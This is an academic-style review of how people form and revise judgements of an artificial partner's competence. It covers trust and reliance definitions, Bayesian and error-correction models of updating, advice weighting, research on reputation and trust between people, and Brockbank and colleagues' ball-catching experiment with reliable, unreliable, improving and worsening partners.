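# How people judge the competence of artificial agents over repeated interaction, and what this offers tests of machine social intelligence

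## What is competence-based trust, and how would an ideal judge build it?

Competence-based trust is trust based on a judgement of ability. People rely on a colleague, an autopilot or a chatbot because they expect the task to be done well, and they often form that expectation by watching past successes and failures. Research began with trust between people, moved on to automated machinery, and now extends to AI systems.

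Brockbank, Wang and colleagues (2022) used a simple video game to study this judgement in *How do people incorporate advice from artificial agents when making physical judgments?* The player has to catch a ball launched from the edge of a circle. In each of the 96 rounds, an artificial partner first suggests where to put the paddle. The player leaves the paddle there or moves it, launches the ball, and sees whether the paddle catches it. Some partners are good, some are poor and some change as the game goes on, and the player has to work out which kind they have from the suggestions and the results.

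Over those rounds, the player forms a belief about how good the partner is and settles into a way of using its suggestions. Much of the older research confused the two.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a willingness to depend on another agent when one has something to lose if it fails. This definition is based on one from research on workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that it will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. The paper's definition covers only parties that seem to act with a will of their own. By this definition, a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather.

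That restriction is hard to apply to machines. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* widened the idea by defining trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they could lose something. Trust is a willingness in one definition and an attitude in the other, but in both it is a state of mind, separate from anything the person does.

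Trustworthiness is a property of the partner. The part that matters here is competence, which is how well the partner can do the task at hand, whatever its intentions. Reliance is a person's behaviour towards the partner's contribution, which they may accept, revise, check or ignore.

Trust affects whether people rely on a system, but so do other factors, such as workload and confidence in one's own skill. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. According to Mayer and colleagues, people act on their trust in another party only if it exceeds the risk they see in the situation. A supervisor might therefore give an employee a routine account but keep a critical one, with the same opinion of the employee in both cases. People can also cooperate without trust. For example,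 an employee may cooperate with a colleague they distrust because they know a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm.

In this model, a good outcome from relying on someone raises their perceived qualities and a bad one lowers them, which alters trust at the next meeting. The ball game repeats this loop 96 times.

Calibrated trust rises and falls with the partner's actual competence. Lee and See call trust "overtrust" when it exceeds what the system can do and "distrust" when it falls short. In one of their examples of overtrust, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In an example of distrust, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

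Lee and See separate calibration from resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of ability. Someone who gives a trust score of 55 to a partner that succeeds 20% of the time, and 60 to one that succeeds 80% of the time, ranks them correctly but has very poor resolution. Lee and See also describe specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function of the system rather than the whole system.

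### Ability and intention

Competence is only part of what people judge in one another. Mayer and colleagues divide perceived trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the set of skills that lets someone perform in a particular domain. Benevolence is how much they seem to want to do good to the truster, apart from any profit to themselves. Integrity is keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable.

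Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently. In an example from Mayer and colleagues, a possible mentor who knows the company very well may have no particular attachment to a junior employee, who would then hesitate to admit a mistake to them. A kind mentor who does not understand the company could damage the employee's career. Ability is also specific to a domain, so a firm may trust a skilled analyst with technical work but not with a first call to an important customer.

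The social psychologists Fiske, Cuddy and Glick argue in *Universal dimensions of social cognition* that anyone meeting a stranger has to judge first whether that person intends good or ill, and then whether they can carry out those intentions. They call these dimensions warmth and competence. Ability in the first scheme corresponds closely to competence in this one, while benevolence and part of integrity fall under warmth. For a machine, warmth is best read as how far its aims appear to agree with one's own, which leaves open whether it has feelings.

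Both dimensions seem to carry over to robots. Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues (2021), in *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, showed 155 people a video of a robot playing a shell game, guessing which of three shells hid an object. Some viewers saw it guess correctly in three rounds out of four, and others in only one. A second study, with 157 people, varied the robot's warmth by changing how compatible its intentions were with the human player's. Trust rose with competence in the first study and with warmth in the second. However, the participants only watched and had nothing at stake, so the studies are better evidence about first impressions than about trust built up through use.

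The division matters for interpreting failure. Mayer and colleagues note that when an employee does badly, the manager may blame the employee's ability, benevolence or integrity. A partner's wrong answer is evidence about competence only if the person believes the partner was trying to help. The ball game avoids this ambiguity by presenting the partner as a helper throughout and varying only its accuracy.

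### Measuring trust and reliance

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, and the five measures that recur in this field each pick up something else along with it.

The easiest measure of trust to collect is a rating of how much people trust the partner, or of how likely they think it is to be right next time. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for the use of generative AI, scores on a recent three-item trust scale responded to changes in a system's trustworthiness and predicted how far people intended to rely on it. People may not act on those intentions, though. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that recorded both ratings and behaviour, and found that the correlation between people's reported trust in automation and their dependence on it was quite low on average. In experiments that manipulated reliability,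 trust ratings rose with reliability twice as fast as dependence did.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) does not necessarily contradict this, although it reports correlations of about 0.80 to 0.95 between trust ratings and the rate at which people switched to the AI's answer. Those figures come from grouping all interactions by the trust level last reported and comparing the groups, which averages out most of the scatter between individuals. Trust can track reliance closely on average and still be a poor guide to what any one person will do. In the same data, people who reported the most trust also accepted the most wrong answers.

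People can even trust one source more and rely more on another. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI. They thought the experts knew more but found them harder to consult because of social barriers.

A measure closer to behaviour is whether a person revises the partner's suggestions, and by how much. Its main weakness is that people revise bad suggestions more than good ones whatever they think of the partner, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the partner's current error from that of its reputation. Brockbank and colleagues therefore included matched-error trials, on which good and poor partners made errors of the same size. Expectations also complicate the measure. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) predicted that people would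 correct a robot more when they trusted it less, but found strong evidence of the reverse. The paper's explanation is that people hold a highly competent robot to a high standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt until it is plainly about to fail.

Where answers are simply right or wrong, many studies count how often people agree with the AI, how often they switch to its answer, or how often their final answer is correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies and explains why none of these counts shows good judgement. Suppose an AI system is right on 80 questions out of 100. A person who copies every answer scores 80%, which may look skilful even though they have judged nothing. Two better measures use only cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's advice. The first is how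 often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and the second is how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. The person who copies everything scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second. The review also notes that most studies measure reliance one interaction at a time, with little attention to how it develops.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured delegation by having people choose, on every trial, whether to answer a question themselves or let the AI answer for them. This is a clean measure of handing over control, but the choice depends on how people compare the AI with themselves. A confident expert may keep a task that they would hand over if they were worse at it. The measure also leaves out consultation, where someone takes ideas from an AI system and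 then edits or discards them.

Costly checking means spending time, money or points to verify the partner's work. Doing less of it is a sign of trust, which is why Mayer and colleagues proposed scoring monitoring in reverse. Some evidence links it to competence-based trust in particular. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, combined three experiments and found that people looked at an automated system less often when they had more trust in its performance. Trust in how the system worked, or in its purpose, showed no such link. But the amount of checking doesn't show the reason for it. People also check less when they are tired, busy or not very concerned about the result. Raees and Papangelis, for example, contrast an email to one's boss, which is worth getting right, with judging the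 mood of a tweet.

The last measure is partner choice, in which a person decides whether to continue with an agent. It is the closest to the decision people face outside the laboratory. It is also the least specific to competence, because people may stay with a mediocre partner that they like or can't easily replace, and leave a capable one whose aims they doubt.

### The Bayesian benchmark

To say that someone trusts a partner too much, or changes their mind too slowly, one needs a standard. The usual one is the Bayesian benchmark: the estimate of competence that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same starting belief and the same successes and failures. Biswas and colleagues use a common version of it, the Beta-Binomial model. The model treats competence as a fixed but unknown chance of success, and it treats the starting belief (the prior) as if it were a record of earlier trials.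 The estimate is then

estimate = (S × prior mean + successes) / (S + trials)

where S is the strength of the prior, measured in imagined trials. Take a player who begins by thinking that the partner will be right 70% of the time, with S = 10. This is the same as having already seen seven successes and three failures. If the partner fails on the first round, the estimate becomes 7/11, or 0.636. If it succeeds, the estimate becomes 8/11, or 0.727.

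A failure therefore lowers the judge's estimate of the partner by 6.4 percentage points, while a success raises it by only 2.7. The failure moves the estimate further because the judge expected a success, which makes a failure more informative. An ideal judge's estimate will fall more after a failure than it rises after a success whenever it starts above one half, so evidence that people punish machines harshly for a mistake has to be a fall larger than the ideal judge's.

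The strength of the prior matters as much as its mean. One failure lowers a player's estimate from 0.70 to 0.467 if S = 2, but only to 0.693 if S = 100. Players with either prior would be reasoning correctly, but an observer who did not know their starting beliefs might call the first jumpy and the second stubborn.

Biswas and colleagues get around this by measuring the strength of the prior, S. Before a task, they ask people how likely the AI is to be right, and then what they would believe if its next answer were correct or incorrect. In the model, the gap between the last two estimates equals 1/(S + 1). If someone says 0.727 and 0.636, the gap is 0.091, or one eleventh, so S is 10. The researchers can then compare each actual change in belief with the change the model implies. Updating is conservative when beliefs move in the right direction but by less than the model implies.

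A weakness of the method is that it depends on people being able to predict their own reactions. Biswas and colleagues had to plan for answers that made no sense under the model, such as a higher estimate after a failure than after a success, and tested several ways of handling them.

### When the partner changes

The formula above uses only the total numbers of successes and failures, not their order. This is right for a partner whose ability stays the same but badly wrong for one that learns.

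Suppose a partner succeeds on 20% of its first 48 trials and on 80% of the next 48. Its average over the whole record is 50%, although its current ability is 80%. The player who started at 0.70 with S = 10 would end with an estimate of about 0.52. They would reach the same estimate for a partner that fell from 80% to 20%, even though they ought to treat the two partners very differently from then on.

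Recent evidence has to count for more. The simplest way to arrange this is the error-correction rule, a standard rule in theories of learning:

new = old + rate × (outcome − old)

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The term in brackets is the surprise, and the rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the surprise goes into the new estimate. At a rate of 0.1, a failure lowers an estimate of 0.70 to 0.63, and a success raises it to 0.73. Older outcomes lose weight with each trial, and at this rate a result from ten trials back has about a third of the weight of the latest one. For the partner that jumped from 20% to 80%, the estimate ends close to 0.80 on average.

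This rule gives noisier estimates than simple counting when a partner's ability is constant. For a partner that stays at 80% throughout, the estimate never settles and typically varies by about 9 points either side of the true figure, while simple counting over 96 trials comes within about 4 points. A higher rate tracks change faster but makes the estimate noisier. The best rate depends on how often and how quickly the partner's ability is likely to change.

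The two rules are similar, because the Bayesian estimate can take the same form, with a rate of 1/(S + trials so far). For the player with S = 10, the rate is 1/11 on the first trial and 1/106 on the ninety-sixth. The Bayesian judge of a fixed partner therefore also corrects errors, but by less and less as the record grows. An ideal judge who thought the partner might be changing would keep the rate higher. Giving extra weight to recent results is therefore an error only if the partner is stable, and the person may have good reason to think it is not.

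How far back people look when judging a source may depend on the kind of source. According to eLife's *Reliable sources*, they judge a human adviser more on the longer record and an inanimate cue more on recent experience, and they are slower to change their view of the human when new evidence contradicts it. People could plausibly judge an artificial agent that talks and gives advice in either of these ways.

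### Combining two opinions

Knowing how good a partner is does not yet say what to do with its suggestion. In the ball game the player also has an opinion about where the ball will land, and has to combine the two. The standard answer is to weight each estimate by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its typical error. If the errors are independent, and neither side leans consistently in one direction, the weight on the partner is

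weight on partner = own spread² / (own spread² + partner's spread²)

where spread means the standard deviation of the errors. Say the player's own judgements have a spread of 20 degrees. A partner with a spread of 10 degrees gets a weight of 400/500, or 0.80. A partner with a spread of 48 degrees gets 400/2,704, or about 0.15. If the player thinks that the ball will land at 100 degrees and the partner suggests 130, the best placement is 124 degrees with the good partner and about 104 with the poor one.

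Brockbank and colleagues gave their reliable and unreliable partners those two spreads. The paper lists them as variances, but they produce the intended success rates of about 80% and 20% only if they are treated as standard deviations.

Under these assumptions, combining even the poor partner's suggestion with the player's own view reduces the spread from 20 degrees to about 18.5. The good partner's suggestion reduces it to about 9. A player therefore loses little accuracy by ignoring a weak partner altogether, but a lot by accepting all of its suggestions.

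The ideal weight for the partner's suggestion depends on these assumptions. If the player and partner tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because the same launch angles fool them both, the partner's suggestion adds less. Once the correlation between their errors reaches about 0.42, the partner with a spread of 48 degrees should get no weight. A partner that always points 15 degrees too far clockwise is easy to use once the player has noticed, because the player can subtract the 15 degrees. But it would look incompetent to a player who only counted its successes and failures.

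### When to check

When the partner delivers finished work, such as a translation or a block of code, a person often cannot blend it with an answer of their own and has to decide whether to check it. The simplest rule is to check when the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the effort of checking, assuming the check would catch the error.

Suppose a person loses 10 points for an uncaught error and 1 point for each check. If their partner is right 80% of the time, not checking loses 2 points on average, so they should check. If the partner is right 95% of the time, not checking loses only half a point on average, so they should let the work through. The break-even point is 90%. If an uncaught error loses 100 points instead, the break-even point rises to 99%, so a person who had stopped checking the 95% partner should start again, even though their opinion of the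 partner hasn't changed. This puts numbers on the threshold of Mayer and colleagues. A researcher can also use a person's choice to infer their estimate of the partner. Someone who gives up 1 point to avoid a possible loss of 10, and who is only trying to maximise their score, must think the chance of an error is at least 10%.

A check that finds only half of the errors has half the expected benefit. In the example with the 80% partner, the benefit drops to 1 point, which only makes up for the point spent on checking. The rule also ignores what the judge can learn from a check. In the ball game, the player sees the result of every round without checking, but when the partner translates into a language the judge cannot read, a check may be the only way to learn whether the partner was right. If that judge stops checking at 90%, they also stop collecting evidence and will not notice if the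 partner later gets worse, so it can make sense to keep checking occasionally past the simple rule's stopping point.

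## What does research on trust between people predict?

An ideal judge would weight a partner's suggestion by its precision and revise its opinion of the partner by a fixed rule. Psychologists and economists have long studied how people do this with human partners, and their results may also apply to artificial ones. Christoforakos and colleagues point to the idea that "computers are social actors", meaning that people treat machines with the same social habits they use with one another. But they also cite studies in which people were more sceptical of machines than of other people, so results about human partners provide only hypotheses about artificial ones.

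### How much weight people give to advice

If two people are equally good at a task and make independent errors, the precision rule gives each of their opinions a weight of one half. People tend to give an adviser much less. For Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, 30 students estimated the dates of 15 events from the last 300 years. They then saw each question again, next to their own first answer and the answer of another student, and gave a final estimate. They earned a bonus for every estimate that was more accurate than average, so they had a reason to use the advice well. Yaniv measured its influence as

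weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the student ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. The average was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than one half. In the paper's sample question, someone who first dated the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 gets the advice "1830". A weight of 0.27 would move the answer to 1885, while averaging the two dates would put it within two years of the true date, 1869. Advice made the students more accurate, but they could have gained more from it.

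Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they can recall the reasons for their own answer but don't have access to the adviser's. This fits the paper's finding that students who knew more about the subject discounted advice more heavily. Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* describes an evolutionary alternative, that it is safer to favour our own beliefs because other people may try to mislead us. According to the review *Social information use and social information waste* (2021), discounting is pervasive and no single explanation covers all of it. If Yaniv's explanation is right, people should give more weight to advice from a machine that shows its reasoning. The evolutionary explanation implies that they should give more weight to a machine with no interests of its own, even if it explains nothing.

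Discounting also depends on when the advice arrives. Cognition and Culture also reports that people who see other opinions before forming their own do not show the bias. In the ball game the partner suggests a position first, so players may discount its suggestions less than Yaniv's students did, or even favour them.

Finally, Yaniv found that people give advice less weight the further it lies from their own first estimate. This complicates comparisons between good and poor partners. A poor partner makes wild suggestions more often, so people would give its advice less weight on average even if they never formed an opinion of the partner. Matched-error trials partly solve this problem.

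### Losing and gaining a reputation

People also learn which advisers to listen to. In three studies reported in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured how much weight people gave to advice, and in a fourth they measured how much people would pay for it. People formed opinions of advisers quickly but revised them unevenly. Yaniv and Kleinberger conclude that a good reputation may be easier for an adviser to lose than to gain.

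The Bayesian benchmark requires some of that unevenness. In the Beta-Binomial model, if a judge expects an adviser to be right with probability p, the adviser needs p/(1 − p) successes to make up for one failure. That is nine successes at an expected success rate of 90%, and one at 50%. At 20% the imbalance reverses, and it takes four failures to cancel one success.

Trust in a stranger is especially easy to lose because no evidence supports it. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) notes that people often place surprisingly high trust in strangers, assuming that others are trustworthy until they prove otherwise. If someone expects a stranger to be reliable 90% of the time, but that prior is worth only two imagined trials, a single failure lowers the estimate to 60%.

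One way to isolate a real bias is to have people start out expecting success half the time, because a success and a failure should then change their expectations by the same amount.

Some evidence also suggests that a good reputation can be harder to change than a bad one. In *Neurocomputational mechanisms of biased impression formation in lonely individuals* (2023), participants learned over 48 trials that one adviser was honest and another was not, and then the advisers' behaviour changed. Participants began to follow the adviser who had become honest, but they also kept following the one who had stopped being honest. The advisers differed in honesty rather than skill, so the result does not directly contradict Yaniv and Kleinberger, but it makes it unsafe to assume that advisers always lose a good reputation faster than they gain one.

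### Evidence of ability and evidence of character

A 1979 theory by Reeder and Brewer seems to predict the opposite of Yaniv and Kleinberger's result. As Kim and colleagues explain it, people believe that someone of low ability cannot perform above their level, but that someone of high ability may do badly when they lack motivation or opportunity. People would therefore treat one success as strong evidence of ability and one failure as weak evidence against it. For example, after hearing a pianist play a difficult sonata well, they would still believe the pianist was able to play it even if the next week's performance was poor.

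The pattern is reversed for character. People assume that a dishonest person will behave honestly when it pays or when someone is watching, but that an honest person will never steal. They therefore treat one theft as much stronger evidence of bad character than one honest act is of good character.

If success is more informative about ability than failure is, an adviser should be able to gain a reputation for skill easily and lose it slowly. One way to resolve the conflict is to consider how common each kind of behaviour is. Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov, in *Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions in the morality and ability domains*, argue that people give more weight to behaviour they think is rare. Outstanding performances and seriously immoral acts are both rare, so this one principle would explain both halves of Reeder and Brewer's theory.

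How rare a success or failure is depends on the difficulty of the task. Suppose an ideal judge thinks a partner is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. On a hard problem, skilled partners succeed 60% of the time and unskilled ones 5%. A success raises the probability that the partner is skilled from 50% to 92%, while a failure lowers it only to 30%. On an easy problem, skilled partners succeed 99% of the time and unskilled ones 80%. A success now raises the probability only to 55%, but a failure lowers it to 5%. The judge would therefore give more weight to success on the hard problem, consistent with Reeder and Brewer, and more weight to failure on the easy one, consistent with Yaniv and Kleinberger.

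The two lines of research may also address different questions. Reeder and Brewer's theory is about what a person is capable of, but someone deciding whether to take advice needs to know how often the adviser will be right. A student who once solved an olympiad problem has shown talent but might still be a poor choice to check a tax return. Judgements of intention could add to the difference, because a client may take bad advice as a sign that the adviser was careless or had something to sell, and failures weigh heavily in judgements of character. That part of the penalty for failure should disappear for a machine whose aims are not in doubt.

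An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping a partner's record the same while changing the difficulty of the task, the question people answer about the partner, or the partner's apparent motive. Reputation can also affect the advice itself. In the economic model in *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025), an expert's advice depends on whether their private evidence passes a threshold. If failures are at least as informative as successes, that threshold stays the same or rises as the expert's reputation improves, so a better reputation can make an expert more cautious.

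The theory's account of character also has limits. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* (2017) looked at moderate traits and everyday behaviour in Italian and American samples. Participants thought a moral person was more likely to act immorally than an immoral person was to act morally, the reverse of what Reeder and Brewer would expect. Bad acts may therefore have a strong effect mainly when they are serious.

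People also let evidence about morality affect their judgements of ability, and the reverse. *If Immoral Then Unable* (2026) examined this in four experiments with 1,418 participants. In the first, participants wrote down examples of moral, immoral, competent and incompetent behaviour, then rated the moral and immoral examples for ability and the others for morality. They inferred low ability from immoral behaviour more strongly than they inferred low morality from incompetent behaviour. People might therefore judge a machine less competent after it did something that looked dishonest, even if its performance hadn't changed.

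### Repairing trust after a failure

If people read failures of ability and character differently, the same response will not repair trust after both. An apology confirms that the person was at fault, which lowers trust, but it also expresses regret, which suggests that they will try to do better. A denial does not promise improvement, but it may persuade people that the person was not at fault.

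In two studies, Kim and colleagues compared apology and denial by an applicant for an accounting job who was accused of having filed an incorrect tax return in a previous job. The accusation was either that the applicant knew the tax rules poorly or that the error was deliberate. Apology repaired trust better when the accusation was about competence, and denial repaired it better when the accusation was about integrity. Reeder and Brewer's theory implies this result, because it holds that people infer little about ability from one admitted mistake but a lot about character from one admitted dishonest act.

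Trust also recovered better if the candidate had apologised and evidence of guilt later emerged, or had denied the accusation and evidence of innocence later emerged. Denial is therefore risky when the accusation may turn out to be true.

*Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) reports two laboratory studies, with participants from two countries, in which reticence was a poor response to both kinds of accusation. Like an apology, it fails to dispel suspicion of guilt, and like a denial, it gives no sign that the person will do better.

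The participants in these experiments judged a stranger after one accusation. People who have worked with a partner for 96 rounds have a long record to judge by, so what the partner says should affect their judgment less. The experiments also tested what people thought of the candidate, not whether the candidate improved, so an apology can raise trust in someone who will make the same mistake again.

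### Why trust games mostly measure goodwill

Economists usually study trust with money. In 1995, Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe gave each of 32 players $10 and let them send any part of it to an anonymous stranger. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the stranger decided how much to give back. A purely selfish stranger would keep everything, and a sender who expected this would send nothing. Yet 30 of the 32 senders sent something, and the average was about $5.

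The game involves trust because the sender takes a real risk on another person. But returning money takes no skill, so the only risk is that the stranger chooses not to. The amount sent therefore reflects expected goodwill, mixed with the sender's own generosity and appetite for risk, and provides almost no evidence of how competent the sender thinks the stranger is.

Repeating the game gives players a record to learn from, but it is still a record of willingness. In Camerer and Weigelt's 1988 experiment, lenders dealt with a borrower over a series of rounds without knowing whether that borrower earned more by repaying or by keeping the money. Borrowers who earned more by keeping it tended to repay in the early rounds, which kept the loans coming, and to default more often towards the end. Lenders therefore had to judge whether good behaviour was sincere or strategic. Someone watching a partner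 try to catch a ball doesn't have to make that judgement if the partner is always trying, because nobody can fake an ability they don't have, although a capable partner could hide one.

An experimenter could turn a trust game into a test of perceived competence by replacing the partner's decision to return the money with a task the partner tries to do and may fail.

Goodwill still affects how people use advice. *Trust is a two-way street* (Haran and Weisel, 2025) proposes that people follow advice more after the adviser has shown trust in them, although showing trust normally has no bearing on the adviser's accuracy. A friendly artificial partner could gain influence in the same way without being more competent. An experiment on competence therefore has to keep the partner's manner constant.

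### Expectations and confidence

Chang, Doll and colleagues used a repeated trust game in 2010 to study how first impressions combine with experience. Participants invested money with partners whose faces looked more or less trustworthy and who differed in how often they returned a share. Both factors influenced how much participants invested. The model that best described their choices treated trustworthiness, which in this game meant goodwill, as a belief that starts from the first impression and changes with experience.

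Leong and Zaki's 2018 experiments deal more directly with competence. Participants watched financial advisers predict whether a stock would rise or fall. The advisers' accuracy was above, at or below chance. Even after repeated feedback, participants overestimated the advisers' accuracy and bet on their predictions more often than the record justified. A model described this behaviour well by assuming that people began with high expectations and gave more weight to outcomes that fitted them. When the researchers gave participants realistic expectations at the start, the excess optimism disappeared.

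Only the second of these assumptions departs from ideal reasoning. A Bayesian judge with a strong favourable prior would also be slow to give up on a poor adviser, but would not treat a failure as weaker evidence merely because it was unwelcome. The effect also works in the opposite direction to Yaniv and Kleinberger's asymmetry, because it protects a good reputation. The pattern may be different again outside the laboratory. *Contrast bias, not confirmation bias, shapes daily impression updating* (2026) found contrast bias in how people revise everyday impressions of people and things. Studies of artificial partners therefore need to measure people's expectations before the first trial.

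*Too arrogant for their own good* summarises research indicating that people are more likely to use advice if the adviser is confident or experienced, or if they paid a lot for it. Confidence is useful evidence only if it rises and falls with accuracy, so a partner that always sounds certain doesn't help people decide which of its answers to check.

People's confidence in their own answers also affects how much they trust an adviser, especially when nobody tells them the right answer. Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), in *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation*, tested whether people use their own confidence as a substitute for feedback. In a difficult visual task, participants came to trust advisers who agreed with them, and agreement counted for more when they had been confident of their answer. This works well if participant and adviser make independent errors,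 since a confident person is usually right, and so is anyone who agrees with them. If both tend to make the same mistakes, agreement makes a poor adviser look good. Players in the ball game need this shortcut less because they see the result of every round, but someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may have few other ways to judge its answers.

### Early and late performance

The order of a person's successes and failures can also mislead observers. In 1968 Jones, Rock and colleagues had participants watch a person attempt 30 difficult multiple-choice problems. The person always got 15 right. For some participants most of the correct answers came early, for others most came late, and for a third group they came in random order. Participants who saw the strong start remembered more correct answers than those who saw the strong finish, and predicted a higher score on the next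 set of problems. Psychologists call this a primacy effect. *Order effects in assessments of sporting ability* (Smith, 2009) describes the experiments in detail.

The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would be impressed by improvement, so they ran four more experiments to find out what was wrong. They filmed the performer to keep facial expressions and manner the same in every condition. They told some participants that their own scores would be made public, in case people were inflating the performer's ability to protect their pride. In another experiment, participants only watched the performer. They also compared men and women. The primacy effect appeared every time. They explained this by proposing that observers decide early how able someone is and then attribute later changes to luck or effort.

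Neither of the simple ideal judges would do this. A judge who counts successes would rate the two performers equally, and one who gives extra weight to recent results would favour the improver. Suppose the declining performer solves two-thirds of the first 15 problems and one-third of the rest, and the improver does the reverse. A judge who starts at 50% and uses the error-correction rule with a rate of 0.1 would end, on average, at about 39% for the declining performer and 61% for the improver.

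Later research found that the primacy effect depends on whether observers think the performer can learn. Jones and Welsh argued in 1971 that the original problems gave no opportunity for learning, because the performer either knew the answer or had to guess. They replaced the problems with a strategy game in which one player fell behind at first, then drew level. Observers now judged the improving player to be smarter. In Butler's 2000 study of mathematics scores, people who believed that ability is fixed inferred more ability from declining scores, while people who believed that it can grow inferred more from rising scores. Cooper, Lowe and Baron (1976), in *Pattern of past performance and expected future performance*, also reported that the primacy effect reversed when the question was about future performance.

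The timing of the judgement may matter just as much. Smith showed players of ultimate frisbee, a team sport, clips of someone catching and throwing, with the successful clips either first or last. Players who gave one rating at the end favoured the strong start, while those who gave a rating after each clip showed no effect of order. A control group given the same pauses but no ratings still favoured the strong start, so the extra time did not explain the difference. When Smith put an unrelated task halfway through the footage, the later clips counted for more. But in an earlier experiment with football clips, Greenlees and colleagues found that the strong start had the advantage even among people who gave a rating after each clip. Smith notes that these were single overall ratings and may not have made people reconsider fully.

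Unlike in the original experiments, players in the ball game act on their opinion of the partner in every round, and some partners really do get better or worse. Early performance should therefore influence players' behaviour during the game less than it influences a trust rating at the end. Beliefs about the technology should matter too, because a player who thinks the partner is a finished program has more reason to dismiss its improvement as luck than one who thinks it is learning.

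### Judging the process as well as the result

Even small children judge competence by more than successes and failures. In 2019, Leonard, Bennett-Pierre and Gweon found that preschoolers deciding which of two people was better at a task considered both how efficiently each person worked and how good the result was. Brockbank and colleagues cite this study and a 2021 review by Gweon to support the view that such inferences appear early and depend on ideas about how people behave and how difficult a task is. A child who understands difficulty can see that finishing a hard puzzle is stronger evidence of competence than finishing an easy one, which is the distinction that Reeder and Brewer's theory depends on.

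Process is harder to interpret in a machine than in a person. A person's speed often reflects practice, but a program may produce good and bad answers equally fast. Players in the ball game could judge their partner's methods only from its suggestions, the results of those suggestions and a short "thinking" animation. If people judge machines by what they have learned about human skill, a quick or fluent machine may seem more competent than its results justify.

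### Predictions for artificial partners

Several of these predictions conflict. For instance, high expectations should make a partner's early failures count for less, while the asymmetry in reputations should make them count for more. An experiment that measures expectations first and varies the difficulty of the task has the best chance of distinguishing between the predictions.

| Prediction | Research on people | Result that would count against it |
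|---|---|---|
| People who form their own view first give a partner's suggestion less weight than its accuracy deserves. | Yaniv | They weight suggestions by their precision. |
| A partner loses a good reputation more easily than it gains one, even after allowing for the Bayesian benchmark. | Yaniv and Kleinberger | Starting from an expected success rate of one half, successes and failures have equal effects. |
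| On hard tasks, a success changes judged competence more than a failure does. On easy tasks, a failure changes it more. | Reeder and Brewer; Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues | Difficulty makes no difference. |
| Signs of bad intent lower judged competence as well as warmth. | *If Immoral Then Unable* | Only warmth falls. |
| Apology works better than denial after an error of skill, and denial works better after an accusation of dishonesty. | Kim and colleagues | The same response works best in both cases. |
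| People with high initial expectations discount a partner's early failures. | Leong and Zaki | They give expected and unexpected outcomes the weight that the benchmark implies. |
| People use advice more when the partner sounds confident. | *Too arrogant for their own good* | Stated confidence has no effect on reliance. |
| Without feedback, people trust a partner that agrees with their confident answers, even if both make the same mistakes. | Pescetelli and Yeung | Agreement has no effect on trust, or people allow for shared errors. |
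| In a single rating at the end, people judge a declining partner abler than an improving one with the same total. | Jones, Rock and colleagues; Smith | They rate the two equally or prefer the improver. |
| This advantage shrinks or reverses when people judge the partner every round or believe that it can learn. | Jones and Welsh; Butler; Smith | The advantage stays the same. |
| When results are equal, people judge the more efficient partner to be more competent. | Leonard, Bennett-Pierre and Gweon | Only results affect the judgement. |

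## Can people tell how good an artificial partner is when its ability changes?

In Brockbank and colleagues' ball game, players came to treat good and poor partners differently, even when the partners made the same error. It is less clear whether players recognised that a partner was getting better or worse. They seemed to respond more to decline than to improvement, but the way the partners changed could produce this pattern without any bias in the players.

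### How the partners differed

The researchers recruited 256 adults online and analysed the results of 244 after losing 12 to technical problems. Each player kept the same partner for all 96 rounds. The partner was reliable for 57 players, unreliable for 67, improving for 65 and worsening for 55.

The program simulated each partner's predictions by adding a random error to the ball's true landing point. The errors followed a von Mises distribution, a bell curve wrapped around a circle, and were equally likely to fall on either side of the landing point. Their spread was about 10 degrees for the reliable partner and 48 degrees for the unreliable one, which gave the success rates of about 80% and 20%.

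The improving partner's spread started at 48 degrees and shrank by the same amount every 12 rounds, reaching 10 degrees in the last 12. The worsening partner went through the same steps in reverse.

Equal steps in spread produce unequal steps in success rate. The success rates of the constant partners imply that the paddle reached about 13 degrees to either side of its centre. With that paddle, the improving partner would have succeeded on roughly 21% of rounds in the first block of 12, then 24%, 27%, 31%, 37%, 46%, 59% and finally 80%. It was a poor partner for most of the game and became good only near the end. The worsening partner dropped below 50% as early as the third block.

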